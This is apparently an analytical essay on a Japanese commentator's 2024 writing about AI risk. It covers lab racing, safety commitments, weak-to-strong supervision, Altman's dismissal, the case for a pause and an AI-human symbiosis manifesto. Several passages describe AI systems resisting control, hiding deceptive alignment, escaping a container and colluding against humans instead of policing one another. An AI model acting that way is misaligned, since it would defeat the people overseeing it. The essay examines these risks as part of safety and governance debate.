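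AI chips suggest how fast capital can grow when investors are eager. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. At 2.5 times a year, seventeenfold growth takes about three years and 340,000-fold growth about fourteen. Chips also appear on both sides of bioshok's formula, since they run both the thinking and the simulations. Laboratories and pilot plants would probably grow more slowly, at least until robots could build them.

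Even with a reliable σ, we would not know which inventions a century of progress would bring. bioshok's list of what such a century would and would not produce is a guess, and few people have tried to do better. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes stating assumptions about the AI workers, such as their number, their speed and the machines they control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop a particular technology. For mind uploading or atomically precise manufacturing, this would address bioshok's guess more directly than a better value of σ, because nobody knows whether either is fifty or five hundred years of ordinary progress away.

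## How bioshok judges safety and leadership at the labs

bioshok's main complaint about AI development in the 2024 document is that abilities are growing much faster than safety work. bioshok3 puts the number of alignment researchers at about 400, out of some 100,000 people doing AI research, or one in 250. The figure is rough, because researchers disagree about what counts as alignment, and it measures effort more than progress. Still, even if the true number were ten times as high, alignment would occupy only 4% of the field.

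bioshok calls a worldwide halt to AI development unrealistic and says that developers who take safety seriously also have to hurry, or somebody less careful will build advanced AI first.

### Why careful developers would hurry

*Racing through a minefield*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Someone who walks slowly can check the ground, but others may run past, and a mine that any of them sets off could kill everyone. bioshok takes from the essay the idea that careful developers may always need enough power to "contain" careless ones, that is, to keep them from deploying misaligned AI. Aligned systems could help, for instance by looking for signs of dangerous projects around the world. On this view, a careful lab improves safety by staying ahead of careless ones.

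The document adds that national security concerns will make governments unwilling to stop. It also cites Bostrom's argument that advanced biotechnology or nanotechnology might threaten humanity before superintelligence exists to help manage them. If so, building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, might minimize total risk.

bioshok also sees some merit in the strategy OpenAI published in February 2023, which held that the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. If AGI comes early, there are fewer spare chips on which it could suddenly expand, so people get more time to find and fix problems. But this works only if the hurry to build AGI doesn't also speed up the building of chips. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which makes the argument much harder to accept. bioshok did not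 treat the matter as settled even in 2024, and told readers to follow the debate over different kinds of pause.

### Three labs that began with fear of AI

bioshok3 traces the leading labs back to people who worried about AI early. In 2009 Shane Legg wrote that Yudkowsky's research institute seemed the best hope for safe AGI. The next year Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm then funded DeepMind. This was before effective altruism had its name, so DeepMind owes more to Yudkowsky's circle than to that movement.

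Hassabis later told Elon Musk that a colony on Mars would not protect people if superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk invested in DeepMind. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who expected humans to merge with machines and the best kind of intelligence to win. OpenAI was founded that December, and bioshok suggests that Musk may have wanted it to protect humanity from Page's outlook. Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

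Anthropic, in turn, came out of OpenAI. Amodei, who had led safety work there, disliked Microsoft's commercial influence and, by bioshok's account, tried to remove Altman from the board before leaving with 15 colleagues. The links to effective altruism are clearest at Anthropic and on OpenAI's board, where Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley both had ties to organisations in or near the movement.

bioshok uses this history to show how far concern about AI risk had spread. It also weakens the race argument. Each new lab could see itself as the careful developer that had to get ahead of the others, and the result was three competitors where there had been one. If everyone in the minefield thinks someone else is the reckless one, the advice to hurry makes all of them run.

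### What the labs could do

The governance chapter presents most of its safety measures through long quotations from other people's work, so the selection shows what bioshok thought worth passing on more than which measures bioshok would prioritize. Under these measures, independent auditors would test large models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone obtain a biological weapon, and dangerous tendencies, such as resisting control. The results would determine whether the developer could train the model further or release it. Developers would also assess the risks of a training run beforehand, increase the size of models gradually, and release them through an interface that lets them monitor misuse. Until researchers know how to control very capable systems, developers should be able to pause.

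bioshok gives information security a section of its own, because other states would have strong reasons to steal an AGI. The defence would have to cover chip suppliers and cloud companies as well as the lab, and people are usually the weakest point. One example concerns a developer who worries about a code-writing model, runs it in a standard software container and considers the problem solved. A proper security argument would rest on as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and the container's reliability is not that certain.

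Some of this soon became official policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. But each company sets its own limits, and a lab that accepts the race argument has a reason to set them high, since stopping would let a less careful rival overtake it.

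### Superalignment and the warning about biology

The document describes OpenAI's Superalignment project as an attempt to align AI that is more capable than the people supervising it. OpenAI launched the project in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, set a four-year deadline, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. bioshok links to the team's first major paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), and presents it as work towards guaranteeing alignment in systems smarter than humans.

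Nobody can yet test how well humans supervise a superintelligence, so Burns and colleagues used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained a GPT-2-level model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. If GPT-4 had only copied its supervisor, it would have done no better than GPT-2. When training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how labs train their models. The result was promising but far from a guarantee, and it provides little evidence about deceptive alignment, one of bioshok's main worries.

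The project lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. The document includes links from as late as June 2024 but presents the project as current. A reader could conclude that OpenAI was putting far more into the problem than it was.

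In the document, bioshok treats Anthropic more as a safety research organisation than as a competitor. bioshok twice repeats its warning that AI could make biological terrorism a practical danger within two to three years. One passage says Amodei gave this warning at the White House in July 2023, but the link leads to a Senate hearing. At the hearing, Amodei said AI might soon supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are hard to learn from books or the internet.

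The warning has held up fairly well. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic scientific training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model's help. Since Anthropic both made the forecast and tested its own model, this is weaker confirmation than an outside study would be. But the precautions cost the companies money and annoyed some legitimate users, so they are hard to dismiss as publicity.

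### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The document's opening list of the year's events includes serious risk from advanced AI as possibly one of the causes. In the later chapter on the labs, bioshok is more cautious and lists several conjectures, including worries about safety, a lack of candour between Altman and Toner, and fear of a race to the bottom. As of 6 January 2024, bioshok writes, the full story was unknown, and it was unclear whether the two sides had clashed over safety at all.

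The best later evidence comes from Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described a 52-page memo written for the independent directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. The memo's central charge of dishonesty did not depend on any discovery that a model had become dangerous.

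This agrees with an outside law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024. According to the summary, the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only the summary, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

Still, the directors could not trust Altman on safety either. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey reports in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), for example, that he told Murati the legal department had exempted a new version of GPT-4 from review by a joint safety board, and that the company's top lawyer did not confirm this.

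bioshok's suggestion therefore survives only in a narrower form. The board does not seem to have dismissed Altman because it thought an AI was about to become dangerous, but false statements about safety reviews contributed to the loss of trust. The motives are also hard to separate, because a director who expects superintelligence soon has more reason to care whether the chief executive is honest.

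Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to restrain the company's leader but could not use it. This matters for the race argument because a plan that relies on careful labs staying ahead needs some way to keep them careful, and OpenAI's safeguard had failed its first serious test.

### The case for a halt

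Advocates of a pause think people call it unrealistic far too quickly. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that an arms race makes sense only if winning is worth something. If the AI is likely to kill everyone, a country gains nothing by building it first. Grace also lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed or given up, such as human cloning and much of nuclear power.

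Whether a careful lab should stop racing depends partly on how safe its own AI would be, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a careless lab's AI would cause a catastrophe with 50% probability and a careful lab's with 10%, and each lab is equally likely to finish first. Racing then carries a 30% risk. If the careful lab stops, the risk is 50% multiplied by the chance that the careless lab carries on, so stopping is better only if that chance is below 60%. But if the careful lab's AI would cause a catastrophe with 40% probability, racing carries a 45% risk, and stopping is better as long as the chance that the careless lab carries on is below 90%.

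bioshok says that alignment shows almost no sign of a solution, which suggests numbers closer to the second case. The less anyone knows about how to make AI safe, the less it helps for the careful lab to win. So the document's pessimism about alignment undermines its argument for hurrying.

The document also contains much of the practical case for a halt. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track far more easily than software, and a few companies and countries control the main steps in making them. bioshok adds that the United States and its allies may be far enough ahead to accept regulation that slows them down. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), proposing international monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of advanced chips.

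The best reply is that such controls would not last. As bioshok notes, better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given ability, and rich states might manage without the newest chips. A halt that bound only the law-abiding would give everyone else the lead. The historical cases are also less encouraging than they look, because human cloning never promised profits or military power comparable to AI's. But a temporary halt could still be useful if researchers spent the time on alignment, and bioshok accepts that even temporary chip controls might gain important time. The document makes a good case that a halt would be hard to enforce for decades, but a much weaker one that a halt of a few years is unachievable.

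bioshok's premise has been more accurate as a political forecast. No leading lab stopped for the six months requested in the March 2023 open letter. Anthropic came closest. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, but Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

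So a leading company can choose to slow down, which the race argument can obscure. But the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but one would expect a small effect when one company delays one training run and its rivals carry on. This supports bioshok's doubts about stopping alone, but it doesn't show that an agreement among all the leading labs would achieve as little.

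In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, challenged another part of the argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded employees to quit. If careful developers must stay in front, this is bad advice, because it would remove the people who make them careful. It makes more sense if those people have little influence and mainly help their employers look responsible. The end of Superalignment fits Bengio's view. Anthropic's delay seven weeks later is some evidence against it, though a six-week postponement is a small result for years of work by safety-minded people at the frontier.

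### Living with superintelligence

In the June 2025 manifesto calling for symbiosis between humans and AIs, Yamakawa also assumes that nobody will stop superintelligence, but has less hope that people can control it. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's report on the July 2025 dialogue, Yamakawa argued that people could not fully control a superintelligence and that it might push humanity aside while pursuing its own goals. Humanity also faces dangers of its own making, such as nuclear weapons. Friendly AIs could help manage these dangers, so people might be more likely to survive with such AIs than without them.

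Yamakawa proposed that AIs should develop ethics favourable to humans by themselves, that other AIs should police the ones that go wrong, and that a treaty should commit humans and AIs to defend each other. Decentralised human groups that AIs trust would manage the transition, which would end with AIs leading. When an audience member asked what humans could offer in return, Yamakawa answered that AIs could learn from the robustness that biological societies have developed over long periods.

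The organisers intended the event for people interested in the manifesto but hesitant to sign it. The report attributes only two remarks to bioshok, who joined the closing panel. The first was that the spread of language models such as ChatGPT was part of the background to growing interest in symbiosis, including among Western thinkers such as Bostrom. The second was that people might resist the idea from a primitive fear, because humanity was facing a superior intelligence for the first time. bioshok was explaining why people accept or reject symbiosis, not claiming that it would work. bioshok's presence on the panel, or later on the council, is not evidence of agreement with the whole programme.

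The obvious objection is that coexistence with a superintelligence already requires alignment, because an AI that doesn't care about people could break a treaty as soon as it was strong enough. Defenders answer that the manifesto is compatible with spending more on alignment and control, and that coexistence doesn't have to be equal. The manifesto is also meant for the case where control has partly failed and the AIs are neither fully aligned nor hostile.

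That is a reasonable thing to prepare for, but AIs may not police one another as planned. When asked in 2024 whether several AIs could keep each other in check, bioshok3 replied that they might gain more by cooperating against humans. The policing AIs would therefore have to be mostly aligned from the start, in which case Yamakawa's institutions might well keep a few bad systems from doing serious harm. Otherwise, humans would have to offer the AIs something worth more than what they could take, and teaching them that biological societies are robust is probably not enough.
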